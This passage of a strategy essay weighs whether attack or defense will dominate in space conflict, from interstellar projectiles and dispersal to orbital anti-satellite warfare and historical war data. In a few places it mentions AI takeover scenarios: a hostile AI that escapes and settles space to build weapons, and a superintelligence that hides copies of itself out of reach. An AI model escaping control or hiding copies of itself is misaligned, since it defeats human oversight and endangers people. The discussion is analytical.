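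The defender can avoid this problem by placing sensors and lasers along the approaches. A station ten light-seconds from the projectile's path detects it after ten seconds and can hit it ten seconds later. In that time, the same acceleration moves the projectile only about two meters. Stations to one side can also push it sideways more effectively, since light pushes in the direction it travels. However, surrounding a single habitat with stations at that spacing, one light-hour out, would take about half a million of them. Defense against projectiles may still require far fewer resources than attack, but most of those resources will go into sensors and waiting lasers, which the launch-to-deflection energy ratio doesn't count.

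Millidge expects attackers to exploit this by sending projectiles in synchronized waves, with decoys, and by splitting each one into many smaller warheads near its target. Each warhead takes less energy to deflect than the original, but the defender has to find and track all of them. He thinks defense still has the advantage, though he is less certain about detecting projectiles than about the energy needed to deflect them.

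### Invasion fleets

Lasers and projectiles can destroy a rival's property but cannot take possession of it. To gain anything, the attacker must eventually send ships that stop at the other end, and stopping is expensive. The attacker can use lasers at home to push a ship up to speed, so that it carries no fuel for that part of the trip. Unless it has some other way to brake, however, it must carry the fuel to slow down, and the attacker has to accelerate that fuel too. For a rocket with exhaust speed u, the mass at launch divided by the mass that arrives is

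((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c))^(c/2u).

If the ship travels at 0.9c and its exhaust leaves at 0.1c, the ratio is about 2.5 million to one. Wiblin says that braking requires about as much equipment again as speeding up, which greatly understates the requirement for a rocket like this. Slower ships need much less fuel. At 0.5c the ratio falls to about 240, but a defender who saw the launch would have 2.5 million years to prepare.

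A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against thin gas, could save most of the fuel, but braking would still be easy to see. A rocket slowing down points its exhaust at its destination, and the drag on a sail gives off radiation in all directions. Millidge expects a large fleet to brake for thousands of years in full view of the defender. Its ships would also be more fragile than projectiles, since each has to carry the machinery to build a new industrial base. Damage that a solid slug would survive could cripple them.

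Invaders that landed would face an established civilization with all its industry nearby, while their own reinforcements were millions of years away. Millidge and Wiblin therefore both place invasion in the last stage of a war, after bombardment has broken the defender's sensors and lasers. The invaders would probably be small self-replicating machines that settle in the wreckage, build copies of themselves and attack from inside. If they succeeded, the attacker would no longer rely on information millions of years out of date. The defender's internal surveillance would have to work almost perfectly even under bombardment, since a few surviving machines could start again. But the machines' industry would give off heat as it grew, which should make them easier to find.

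### What a prepared defender does

The most important defense is to avoid staying anywhere predictable. A cautious civilization would take the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions of mobile habitats, which would burn it in fusion reactors and change course at random. Millidge compares attacking such a civilization to trying "to punch holes in a fog." It would also scatter spare factories and copies of its minds in obscure orbits and leave many of the factories off, since idle machinery gives off little heat for an attacker to detect. Anything that had to stay near a star or black hole would be expendable.

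Defenders would extend their sensors far outside the galaxy and spread clouds of dust along the likely approaches. At 0.9c, a gram of dust hits a projectile with the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT, nearly all of it from the attacker's launch. Such a cloud could damage projectiles and illuminate them for the lasers. Millidge also suggests sheltering important sites behind black holes. His case doesn't depend on this idea, which is doubtful because a black hole's gravity bends passing light into the region behind it.

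The defender would also keep a second-strike capability. Retaliation is a weaker deterrent here than between nuclear powers on Earth, because it would take at least 2.5 million years to arrive and an attacker that expected it could use the time to disperse. The threat of retaliation would mainly force the attacker to divert resources to its own defenses.

Dispersal also has drawbacks. Minds think faster when their parts are close together, so a civilization spread thinly across its galaxy gives up some of the most powerful kinds of thinking. It also uses energy less efficiently than one built around Dyson spheres. A civilization can't wait until it sees a threat to disperse, because a laser attack gives no warning. It would have to accept these losses permanently, even if nobody ever attacked.

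### From cheap deflection to cheap deterrence

The energy needed to launch projectiles would not by itself deter a mature civilization from attacking. Launching a 10^9 kg projectile at 0.9c takes about as much energy as the Sun emits in a third of a second, and the attacker has a galaxy of stars to draw on. In the small model, too, if the defender spends nothing, the attacker spends close to nothing at any cost ratio g.

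Neither Millidge nor Wiblin estimates g. If it were as high as the energy ratio for deflection, about 7 million, and half the prize survived the war, a holder could deter attack with less than a ten-millionth of its wealth. That is much too optimistic, since it counts only the light that does the pushing. Suppose sensors, idle stations, missed shots and the need to guard many places at once raise the defender's expenses 100,000 times. Then g is about 70, and the holder can still deter attack with 0.7% of its wealth. The 100,000 is only a guess, but it shows that the energy ratio could overstate g by a large factor without deterrence becoming a serious burden.

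At g = 70, any inequality between the two sides also matters less. A defender that spent about a seventh of its wealth would force an attacker ten times richer to spend everything it had. This is the stronger kind of protection in McGuire's model, where conquest is unaffordable as well as unprofitable. At g = 3, the same protection against that attacker would be impossible because it would take more than three times the defender's entire wealth.

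The small model leaves out the resources B would lose by dispersing, which could be much more than 0.7%. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk who expects defense to dominate named this loss as a major counterargument. The most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge, and giving them up could make defense take far more resources in practice. But as with other spending on deterrence, an aggressor that feared its neighbors would face the same loss as B.

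### Why the advantage might last

Defense has had the advantage before and lost it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill mentions castles and trench warfare, both of which favored defenders until attackers found new methods. These periods are a poor guide to a civilization whose technology has reached its limits, because there would be no new methods to find. MacAskill argues that if defense were strong at that point, a balance of power could last indefinitely, even if some powers were much weaker than others.

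He says that if star systems are strongly defense-dominant, their first owners could in principle keep them for good, and he calls it plausible that settling space would bring this about. Unlike Millidge, he doesn't work through the weapons. His claim also concerns star systems, while Millidge's argument is strongest for galaxies, and Millidge gives defense only a small advantage between neighboring stars.

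The same commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defense will dominate "in most respects" at perhaps 80%. The commenter argued briefly that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so an attacker would need far more resources than whoever arrived first. The commenter concluded that letting locust-like agents compete without limits would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. To get that figure, the commenter assumed that the future would lose all its value if defense failed and none if it held, and both assumptions are probably too simple.

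The 80% estimate is a personal judgment about physics and strategy, not based on a model. Its author also wanted safeguards until the question is settled. A remaining 20% chance of offense dominance would be serious for B, because B could then lose nearly everything it has.

### What restraint costs if the argument holds

B can use every defense described so far without breaking its promise. It can disperse, watch its borders, deflect projectiles and destroy hostile machines that enter its galaxy. It can also build lasers able to strike back. A may find B's promise hard to verify because the same lasers could start a war. This matters less when A can defend itself with few resources, whatever B intends.

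A then cannot profit from the freedom that B has given up. With g = 70 and s = 0.5, A would have to spend 0.7 units to gain about 0.5 from a neighbor that puts just 1% of its wealth into defense. Almost no holder would be weak enough to be worth absorbing, and A would do better to develop its own galaxy. Wiblin makes the same point about a paperclip maximizer, which would end up with fewer paperclips by invading its neighbors than by staying home and defending what it had.

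This is the stable deterrence of Bressler and colleagues' model, and restraint puts B at little or no competitive disadvantage. B also doesn't need Christiano's majority coalition, because each holder can protect itself, and the strategy-stealing assumption still holds for conquest. B still has to obtain a share of the galaxies before it has anything to defend, and that first division matters more when defense takes few resources.

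Millidge's conclusions depend on the conditions of his scenario. He says that wormholes or faster-than-light travel would overturn them, because the defender's advantage comes mostly from distance and delay. He also assumes that the defender is fully developed and already on guard, and agrees that a first strike could destroy a younger or careless civilization with far fewer resources.

He leaves out spying, diplomacy, wars between coalitions, and attempts to hack or persuade the other side. He suspects, though, that computer security will favor defenders in the long run, because good encryption takes much less computing power to use than to break. He also assumes that each civilization is unified enough to resist hostile ideas. If an attacker could turn some of the defender's own people or machines against it, the attack would start inside the defender's galaxy, and the millions of light-years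 between the two sides would not protect it.

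## The view that attack will keep the advantage and restraint will be costly

Millidge's case for defense holds only if the two sides are millions of light-years apart and have nothing left to invent. Today's rivals meet neither condition. A war in space now would take place among satellites close to Earth, where many officials and strategists think attack has the advantage. Other writers expect that advantage to last, either because interstellar distance favors whoever strikes first or because advanced technology will produce weapons that no defense can stop. If they are right, B's promise rules out the moves most likely to win.

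### War in Earth orbit

The US Army officer Brad Townsend gives the usual reasons for thinking that attackers have the advantage in space in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020). A satellite follows a predictable path, so an attacker knows where it will be. Every kilogram of protection leaves one less for the satellite's mission, while all of a weapon's mass can be used for the attack. Many military satellites take nearly a decade to design and then serve for 10 to 15 years, so the weapon will almost always be newer than the target. A satellite that leaves its orbit to dodge an attack can no longer do its job, so a threat may achieve as much as a hit.

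Alexander Kleitz goes further in *In Defense of Space Offense* (2025). The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz considered defense the stronger form of war. Kleitz argues that its strength came from conditions on the ground, where defenders fight close to their supplies and can hide or fortify, while attackers run out of momentum as they advance. Orbit is transparent and far from everyone's bases, so these advantages mostly disappear. Kleitz concludes that the side that takes the initiative and keeps it will win, and that a defender should respond with a "parallel offensive", an immediate and coordinated counterattack. B's promise allows the counterattack, but it gives A the initiative every time. (An article in The Space Review takes the opposite lesson from Clausewitz and bases its space strategy on the strength of defense.)

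Brian Goodman, a major in the US Space Force, argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) that the attacker's advantage is growing. The cost of a heavy launch to low orbit fell from $11,600 per kilogram in 2004 to $1,500 in 2018, and a country that can put up satellites quickly can also put up weapons quickly. Refueling in orbit will let those weapons maneuver more freely. Satellites could once hide in the gaps between sensors, but 117 government, civil and commercial bodies now share tracking data with one another. Goodman argues that attackers could still surprise defenders despite better tracking, because knowing where a satellite is doesn't reveal what it carries.

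In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million shooting down one of its own satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions. Goodman also uses this cost comparison, putting the ratio of offense to defense at 1 to 4, or g = 0.25, which he considers conservative. But g compares the cost of the weapon with what the owner spent on protecting the target, and Goodman uses the price of the target itself. The satellite had already failed and nobody was trying to protect it, and an expensive, unprotected object is cheap to destroy under almost any offense-defense balance.

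Goodman takes the spread of anti-satellite weapons as a sign that governments agree with him. Townsend thinks governments are arming because they have misjudged the balance. If so, their purchases are poor evidence of the actual balance.

Townsend argues that the balance in space is close to neutral. Armed forces use space mainly to gather and transmit information, and destroying one satellite may not interrupt either activity, because the operator can move a signal to another satellite in moments. The number of active satellites grew from about 500 in 2008 to more than 2,200 by the end of 2019. Many commercial satellites carry both military and civilian traffic, so an attacker has to find the right signal and may draw a neutral country into the war by hitting the wrong satellite. Townsend concludes that attack has a strong advantage against a single satellite, that the balance is roughly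 even for a constellation (a group of satellites doing one job), and that defense has a slight advantage when the attacker aims to deny a whole nation the use of space.

In *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, Collin Van Son estimates that each satellite in SpaceX's Starlink internet constellation costs $1.84 million to build and launch. The type of missile that the United States fired in 2008 costs about $9.5 million, so an attacker spends about five times as much on each kill as the defender loses. Starlink had 3,271 satellites when he wrote. Shooting them all down with one missile each would have cost about $31 billion, and replacing them about $6 billion, though debris from the first hits might have destroyed others at no extra cost. Goodman reaches the opposite result with the same kind of missile because the target in that calculation is a more expensive satellite.

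Constellations don't protect everything. Goodman says that technical constraints prevent the Space Force from moving all its missions to small satellites, and Townsend accepts that nothing can yet replace the few satellites that watch for missile launches. An article from U.S. Space Command argues that American space systems will stay vulnerable unless the country also has offensive forces in space, however resilient the network is. An enemy can also attack ground stations and radio links instead of satellites, and the Mitchell Institute (2025), an American aerospace think tank, warns that China and Russia are fielding weapons against all three. Van Son sets cyberattacks aside because he considers them harder than many people suppose, but he reports that a Russian cyberattack badly disrupted Ukraine's communications on the first morning of the 2022 invasion.

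Even if attack has the advantage in orbit, an aggressor may gain little from it. A destroyed satellite is worth nothing to the attacker, so the surviving prize s is close to zero, and attacking is worthwhile only if it helps to win something on the ground. Orbit is also a poor test of Millidge's argument, which depends on great distances and targets that can dodge. But it resembles the conditions in which a civilization first settles space.

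### Striking first between the stars

Distance can also make neighbors more dangerous, because it hides their intentions. People often call this the "dark forest" argument, after a novel by Liu Cixin in which civilizations hide from one another like armed hunters at night. *MAD with aliens* (Korhonen, 2013) rejects the conclusion but clearly explains the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows.

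1. A civilization that lives on one planet, or a few, can lose everything at once. Any ship fast enough to travel between stars is a weapon that could do this. At half the speed of light, two tonnes of spacecraft would hit with about the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons.
2. The civilization cannot find out what its neighbors intend. Messages take decades or centuries, alien minds may be hard to understand, and nobody can check a promise from so far away.
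3. A neighbor's ability to do harm is therefore a threat, whatever the neighbor wants.
4. If there is always some chance of war, war will come eventually. A later war will be worse, because weapons improve.
5. The safest course is to destroy the neighbor before it can strike. The neighbor can reason in the same way, which makes waiting even more dangerous.

Korhonen points out that American planners once made much the same case. In 1954 a study group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed to President Eisenhower that the United States bring about a war with the Soviet Union before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat.

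This argument does not assume that anyone is greedy or cruel. The attacker wants safety, so it may strike even if the attack would leave nothing worth taking. B is in a particularly bad position because it has promised not to strike first, but neighbors that cannot verify the promise fear it as much as they would fear its twin.

The claim that war will come eventually assumes that the risk does not keep falling. If the chance of war were 1% in every century, the chance of avoiding war for 100,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000. But if the risk started at 1% and halved each century, the total chance of war would be only about 2%. Civilizations that spread out and became harder to destroy would have less reason to fear each other, so the risk might well fall in this way.

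In *Colder Wars* (2009), Gwern Branwen argues that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain in space. He names four features of nuclear weapons that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nothing could stop them, and the victim got too little warning to respond. He thinks all four apply even more strongly in space. An attacker could travel unnoticed to the belt of icy bodies beyond Neptune and send some of them toward the inner planets. About 70,000 of these bodies are more than 100 km across, and a coat of soot would make a moving one hard to see. Shattering it would not help, since the pieces would carry the same total energy toward the target.

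Branwen's worst case is a moon that arrives from another star system at nearly the speed of light. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to even half that speed would take the Sun's entire output for about 25,000 years, and Branwen concedes that defenders might see the effort in time to respond. Accelerating Halley's Comet to the same speed would take only about two hours of the Sun's output, but defenders can use Millidge's method against a comet and push it off course instead of breaking it up.

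His argument against deterrence is stronger. A nuclear attack on Earth leaves evidence of who launched it, because satellites track missiles and fallout contains isotopes that identify the maker. A comet from the victim's own outer belt would leave no such evidence. An attacker could even steal a comet from a second star system and send it at a third, so that the victim would retaliate against the wrong party. This is especially bad for B, which can strike back only at whoever attacked it, whereas a less scrupulous victim could threaten to hit every suspect.

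Branwen argues for part of this view and assumes the rest. He accepts that a network of telescopes with a massive laser would beat any plausible fleet of ships, because a planet can carry far more armor and use its oceans to absorb waste heat. But he argues that an asteroid could carry its own lasers and would only need to survive until impact. He says it is unclear who would win, but assumes for the rest of the essay that the attacker would.

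Korhonen replies that an attacker who wants safety has to succeed completely. Destroying a neighbor that could never do harm makes nobody safer, and a neighbor that could do harm may retaliate if any part of it survives. So the attacker must find every important target, hit each one hard enough, end the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and avoid punishment by third parties. If it is 95% sure of each, its chance of suffering a counterattack is

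1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

At 90% certainty, the chance is 34%. For comparison, Korhonen cites an analysis in which the threat of losing ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold only about 8% of the country's population.

Korhonen gives several reasons to doubt that an attacker could be even 90% sure. If the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the light that prompted it had left the target. By then the victim might have settled other worlds. A weak-looking civilization might also be a decoy that a stronger one had set up to expose aggressors. And a few survivors would be enough to start again. He says that 5,000 people growing by 1% a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. That would take about 1,400 years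 at 1%, or about 700 at 2%, but either is short on the timescale of interstellar rivalry.

The 18.5% figure may be too high, because multiplying the four probabilities treats them as independent, and an attacker with excellent intelligence would probably do well at all four tasks. If success at one guaranteed success at the others, the risk would be only 5%. Even a risk of 18.5% deters only an attacker that sees less danger in waiting. If A thinks a neighbor is 50% likely to destroy it one day, striking first is still safer. Korhonen's reply therefore works best against attackers with moderate fears, and he says it does not cover attacks out of hatred or by accident.

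Korhonen also expects survivors or witnesses to have some chance of working out where the attack came from, which Branwen doubts. Millidge's point that braking ships are easy to see supports Korhonen's view, because a ship sent to push a comet out of the victim's outer belt must first stop there. A small ship might still go unnoticed.

### Civilizations that cannot yet dodge

Korhonen compares hostile neighbors that might be watching Earth today with the United States before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. The neighbors could probably hit humanity hard and might destroy it for good, but humanity gets closer every year to being able to retaliate. Millidge and Wiblin agree that their case for defense doesn't cover this stage. Wiblin says people are "at a maximally vulnerable point" as long as they depend on a few predictable objects, even if these include Mars and a swarm of collectors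 around the Sun.

Wiblin thinks the danger from aliens is small, because nobody has destroyed Earth in the past billion years and people could probably place backup settlements in random orbits within the next thousand years. The past billion years are weaker evidence than they seem, since no one would be here to observe them if an attack had succeeded. But B's promise makes little difference in this case, because a civilization that could destroy Earth from another galaxy would be so far ahead that a young B couldn't strike it first, even if it had no scruples.

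The promise matters more among rivals of similar strength, which are likely to start out close together. At first they might be states on Earth, and later also settlements on Mars and the asteroids. Light crosses the distance between them in minutes or hours. Planets cannot dodge, and none of these rivals would yet have Millidge's far-flung sensors and lasers. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* reports a warning by Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter that Earth would be exposed too, because its strong gravity would speed up any rocks an enemy aimed at it.

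A short period of this kind could settle the outcome permanently. Suppose that g is 0.5 until civilizations disperse and 70 afterward. In the small model with eight weak holders, A grows to 4.2 units by conquest during the first period while B stays at 1. When g rises to 70, A's conquests stop, but B can then catch up only by growing faster than A. If both grow at the same rate, A keeps 81% of the total. Strong defense preserves the division that exists when it arrives, so A has more reason to attack early if it expects defense to become strong later.

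The danger grows the longer this period lasts. If the chance of a successful war of conquest were 5% per century (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance over Wiblin's thousand years would be about 40%. B can reduce its exposure by dispersing early, which its promise permits.

Weak defenses don't always lead to war. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, cited in Nautilus, expects the fragility of space settlements to help keep the peace. A large enough hole in the dome of a sealed colony could kill thousands, so no colony could safely start a war. This deterrent works only if a colony can still retaliate after a first strike. The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical case of one side being able to strike without fear of an equal response, and it ended without an attack. Korhonen gives moral and political reasons for this, but adds that American forces in the late 1940s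 could not have counted on winning a preventive war. It is therefore hard to know whether the United States gave up an advantage by not attacking.

### Weapons that no defense can stop

Some contributors to forums about AI expect attack to win even at the limit of technology. They think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would find at least one weapon that is cheap to build and impossible to defend against. One early candidate is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. An attacker needs only one weapon that works. If there were 20 kinds of weapon, each with an independent 5% chance of defeating all defenses, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64%.

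*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short forum draft, applies similar reasoning to resources. In its scenario, governments or companies control defensive AIs and don't settle space, but a hostile AI escapes and does. The hostile AI could build a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or redirect a space rock large enough to cause extinction. The draft concludes that defenders must use enough resources to beat any weapon someone could build from what they leave unused. It suggests the same rule for scientific discoveries. A commenter objected that a giant laser in space would be fragile and that a cheap projectile from Earth might wreck it. The answer was that a hostile AI could build its weapon farther out.

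The draft's rule follows almost automatically from its main assumption that unused resources or undiscovered science could produce a decisive weapon. The rule also penalizes refusing to expand, which is different from refusing to attack. B can settle space and study weapons as fast as A does without attacking anyone.

Forum contributors also argue that the danger grows with the number of powers that have world-destroying weapons. If each power has a 0.1% chance of using its weapon in any year, the chance that two powers both go a century without doing so is 82%. For a hundred powers, it is about 1 in 22,000. Some contributors conclude that a single authority, perhaps run jointly by the United States and China, should get superintelligence first and then stop everyone else from acquiring such weapons. B could not forcibly disarm powers that had attacked no one, so it would have to rely on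 a less scrupulous power to do so or live with the risk.

Unstoppable weapons might also protect the weak. North Korea's nuclear weapons keep the much stronger United States from imposing its will, and a generous power could likewise deter richer and more ruthless rivals by threatening retaliation. The threat would fail against a superintelligence that had hidden copies of itself out of reach and cared about little besides those copies.

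This case rests mostly on assumptions. Its supporters don't identify a weapon that could destroy habitats scattered across a galaxy, and mirror life threatens one biosphere at a time. They also have to explain why superintelligent defenders would not find countermeasures. Their best point against Millidge is that he considers only weapons based on known physics. A list of possible weapons drawn up in 1900 would have left out nuclear bombs, and his list might have equally serious gaps.

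### What restraint costs if attack keeps the advantage

At g = 0.1 and s = 0.5, B has to spend 83% of its wealth on defense to deter A. Suppose A has no other rivals and trusts B's promise enough to spend nothing on defense. Each side invests whatever it doesn't spend on defense, at a return of 2% a year. After a century, A has 7.2 units and B has 1.4, which is 16% of the total. B's twin would also have 1.4, but its share would be 50%, because A would have had to defend itself against the twin and would have only 1.4 as well. The cost of restraint is therefore 34 percentage points, even though B is no poorer than its twin would be.

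If B cannot afford to deter A, it has to fight. In Bressler and colleagues' model, B then survives an equally armed attacker with probability g/(1 + g), while its twin would have an even chance. When g is below 1 and the winner takes everything, the model therefore implies

cost of restraint = 1/2 − g/(1 + g).

| Cost ratio (g) | B's chance of surviving | Cost of restraint (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
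| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 41 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 49 |

If Goodman's ratio of 1 to 4 is taken at face value and applied to conquest, B's chance of winning a war would be 30 percentage points lower than its twin's. The difference is zero when g is above 1, because the twin would also prefer to let A attack first. The difference can approach 50 points but not exceed it, because an agent that is willing to attack wins only half of its wars against an equal.

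## The view that there is no single balance to predict

Millidge, who argues for defense, and Goodman and Branwen, who argue for attack, all predict which side will have the advantage, at least in a stated place and time. Many political scientists doubt that anyone can make such a prediction in general. They argue that the difficulty of an attack depends on who is fighting whom, what the attacker wants and how well each side uses its weapons. If they are right, B can't know how much its promise will disadvantage it until it knows its neighbors.

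### Skill, doctrine and power

Scholars have traditionally classified weapons by whether they add mobility or firepower. Attackers have to move, so railways and tanks have usually counted as offensive, while rifles and heavy artillery have counted as defensive because they stop people from moving. Lieber (2000) challenges this rule in *Grasping the Technological Peace*. As Blagden (2021) summarizes Lieber's reasons in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, defenders also need mobility to reinforce threatened points and counterattack. Attackers need firepower to break through before reinforcements arrive and to suppress the troops shooting at them.

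Another critic, Jonathan Shimshoni, argues that a creative commander can use almost any technology to give attack the advantage. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, replies that this confuses attack being easier than defense with the attacker being better at war than its victim, since a state may do well by attacking for either reason. His example is tanks. The conventional view is that they favored attack in the 1930s, when few commanders outside Germany knew how to use them. Yet analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought that defense had the advantage between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, when both sides had tanks and understood them. The German victories may therefore reflect a change in the balance of power and be weak evidence that tanks favor attack.

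Glaser and Kaufmann try to remove skill from the measure. They define g for two particular states and assume that both use the available technology as well as anyone could. Their method doesn't require deciding whether a tank is an offensive weapon. Fearon finds it persuasive for a single pair of states, but in adopting it Glaser and Kaufmann give up the idea of one balance for the whole international system. Their defense of the concept therefore doesn't settle which side will dominate in general, because each pair of rivals has its own balance.

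Millidge assumes that both of his civilizations use their weapons optimally. This is more plausible for the far future than for 1940, because a mature civilization has had a very long time to find the best use of its weapons. But Fearon points out that there may be no single best use. For some technologies, the best reply might be to match the other side's deployment, whether offensive or defensive. Two equally rational civilizations with identical weapons could then settle into either pattern, and physics alone would not determine which. In that case, B's promise could help if A can verify it, because it would give A a reason to choose the defensive pattern.

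Blagden doubts that anyone can take skill out of the measure, because technology includes the knowledge of how to use it. Geography also has to be part of the measure, since Germany's army crossed land borders and seized France with relative ease in 1940 but could not cross the English Channel to seize Britain. In Blagden's view, the motive for attacking comes from politics, and the balance affects whether a state that already has a motive thinks it can succeed, so the balance is not an independent cause of war. This fits the case of A and B fairly well, since A is described as willing to attack and the open question is when attacking would work.

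### Different ratios for different attacks

A recent essay on the blog The Course Correct applies the objection to AI and biotechnology. Many people hope that speeding up defensive inventions, such as vaccines or AI tools that repair software, will make attacks in both fields not worth attempting. According to the essay, the most important misconception behind this hope is that there is one balance to shift. The essay illustrates the problem with three imaginary countries.

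| Attack | Attacker's spending : defender's spending | g |
|---|---|---|
| Countryland takes half of Nationplace | 3 : 1 | 3 |
| Countryland takes all of Nationplace | 1 : 1 | 1 |
| Countryland invades Stateground | 1 : 2 | 0.5 |
| Nationplace takes half of Countryland | 1 : 6 | 0.17 |

Nationplace is mountainous, but its population is too small to defend everything. Countryland lies on an exposed plain, and Nationplace has built its forces entirely for attack. The balance therefore depends on the target, the size of the prize, and which side is attacking.

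A promise never to attack would affect these two countries very differently, and an average of their ratios would hide the difference. Suppose the ratios of 3 and 0.17 applied in the small model, with each country spending a fifth of its wealth on defense and half the prize surviving. Countryland would use 0.6 units to gain 0.4, so it would lose nothing by promising not to attack Nationplace. Nationplace would use about 0.03 units to gain 0.4, so the same promise would mean giving up a net gain of about 0.37 units.

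To judge whether a rivalry tends toward war, the essay uses Glaser and Kaufmann's compound balance, which multiplies the ratios for the two directions of attack. Here the product is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, which is below 1, so both countries have a comparative advantage in attacking, even though Countryland's own attack is expensive. Countryland is bad at offense but even worse at defense, so it may decide to strike before Nationplace does. If Countryland had made B's promise, it could not strike first and would have to improve its defenses.

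Better defenses can also backfire. In the essay's example, Countryland builds impenetrable walls along its borders, which raises the ratio for Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance from 1:2 to 3:1. But Stateground has secretly stockpiled biological weapons, and had never used them on Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back. The walls would now contain the disease, so Stateground can attack. If the compound balance between those two is 1:50, the geometric mean of the two rivalries is

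√(3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.24,

or roughly 1:4, although Countryland spent billions on defense alone.

The example is contrived, and the essay concedes that the danger might disappear if people still crossed the walls in large numbers or if Countryland and Stateground became allies. It also says the right way to average is an open question. Averaging is probably the wrong approach for B, because B is in danger if even one neighbor can easily destroy it, however safe it is from the others, and it has ruled out disarming that neighbor by force.

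Prediction can still be possible when the case is fully specified. Millidge specifies the two sides, the distance between them, their level of technology and what the attacker wants. The objection applies to people who extend his conclusion to other pairs of rivals.

### What past wars show

Most historical tests address Van Evera's claim that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon is not convinced by Van Evera's own survey of the evidence. He says its explanation of the nineteenth century depends almost entirely on British and German diplomacy, because Van Evera counts defensive diplomacy as part of the balance. With diplomacy included, the claim comes close to meaning that states that try to avoid war have fewer wars.

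Fearon instead infers the balance from the wars themselves. Between roughly equal opponents, long wars of attrition with few decisive battles indicate that defense is strong, while short, decisive wars indicate that attack is strong. He uses the political scientist Jack Levy's data on great powers to compare two periods, divided at the wars that began with the French Revolution and at the First World War because both changed how observers rated attack and defense.

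| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Average great-power battle deaths, wars involving a great power | 152,000 | 38,620 |
| Median length, wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |

The earlier wars were mostly sieges. Engineers had improved fortresses so much that an invader could not control the land without capturing them, and going around them exposed its supply lines. By Fearon's measure, defense was stronger before 1789 and attack was stronger after 1815. Yet great powers fought each other less than a third as often in the later period, the opposite of what Van Evera's claim predicts.

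Fearon argues that strong defense can make war more likely by making it less of a gamble. When defense is strong, a ruler can fight over border towns with little fear of losing the throne, whereas strong offense makes total victory or total defeat more likely. Suppose a state values a share x of the region's territory at √x, so that it cares more about avoiding elimination than about gaining the last province. A war that ends in total victory or total defeat with equal chances is worth 0.5 to it. If an even split is a third equally likely outcome, the war is worth 0.57, so the state is more tempted to fight.

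This protection depends on A's attitude to risk. An agent that valued every extra unit of territory equally would rate both wars at 0.5, so the larger gamble would not discourage it. Carlsmith's locust-like agents might well be like this, since they want resources for their own sake. Evidence that strong offense made kings cautious is therefore weak evidence that strong offense would restrain such an agent.

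The comparison is also limited because the later period contains only four wars between great powers, and much else changed in Europe after Napoleon. Fearon suggests that governments may have cooperated to keep the peace because they had seen how dangerous attack had become. He also accepts that nuclear weapons count somewhat in favor of the usual view, because they make conquest nearly impossible and no major powers had fought each other for about half a century. But such wars had been growing rarer since 1495.

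Lieber's test covers four developments since 1850: railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He concludes that technology can occasionally favor one side, but that beliefs about a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. Blagden describes three of Lieber's cases of aggression, by Prussia between 1864 and 1871 and by Germany in 1914 and 1939. In each, Lieber finds that leaders attacked to improve their state's position relative to its rivals and used whatever technology they had. Cases like these can't show how many attacks strong defenses prevented because, as Blagden says, wars happen only when at least one side thinks conditions are good enough to gamble on.

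Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, is more favorable to the theory. She treats deterrence as a separate category from defense and studies attacks and conquests among great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997. She finds that technology is "a significant predictor of both conquest and attack". Here, "significant" means unlikely to be due to chance, and the effect could still be small. *Offense-defense theory*, by contrast, counts wars and smaller military disputes across the whole international system. Its statistical models cast doubt on whether shifts in the balance have an important effect on how many occur.

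The two results may be compatible. Fearon warned that it might be hopeless to combine the balances between many pairs of states into one figure for the system, so a test that relies on such a figure could miss effects between particular states. Adams's finding on conquest is also more directly relevant to B than any count of wars, because B's promise puts it at a disadvantage when attacks succeed and benefit the attacker. Even in a century with few wars, each war could destroy its loser.

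### Tabarrok's claim that the balance rarely changes

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that history gives little support to the fear that an AI could defeat humanity by inventing better weapons. His evidence includes a graph of death rates in conflicts over several centuries, which shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in technology. He suggests that the balance is stable because attackers may have to defend later, so whoever invents a powerful weapon has a strong incentive to find a defense against it.

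*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a published response, objects that death rates don't measure the balance, because strong defense can produce long and very deadly wars, as it did in the First World War. It proposes using territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago must have controlled far less than 1%. Territory measures conquest better than deaths do, but it reflects power as well as the balance. Large states may have grown because they became better organized and richer than their neighbors, which could happen at any value of g. Control of territory also became less concentrated when colonial empires broke up after 1945.

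The response is more convincing when it says that a temporary advantage is enough. A people wiped out by a rival gains nothing if the balance later returns to its old level. A stable average over centuries would therefore give B little protection. B is safe only if no single rival ever gains a large enough lead.

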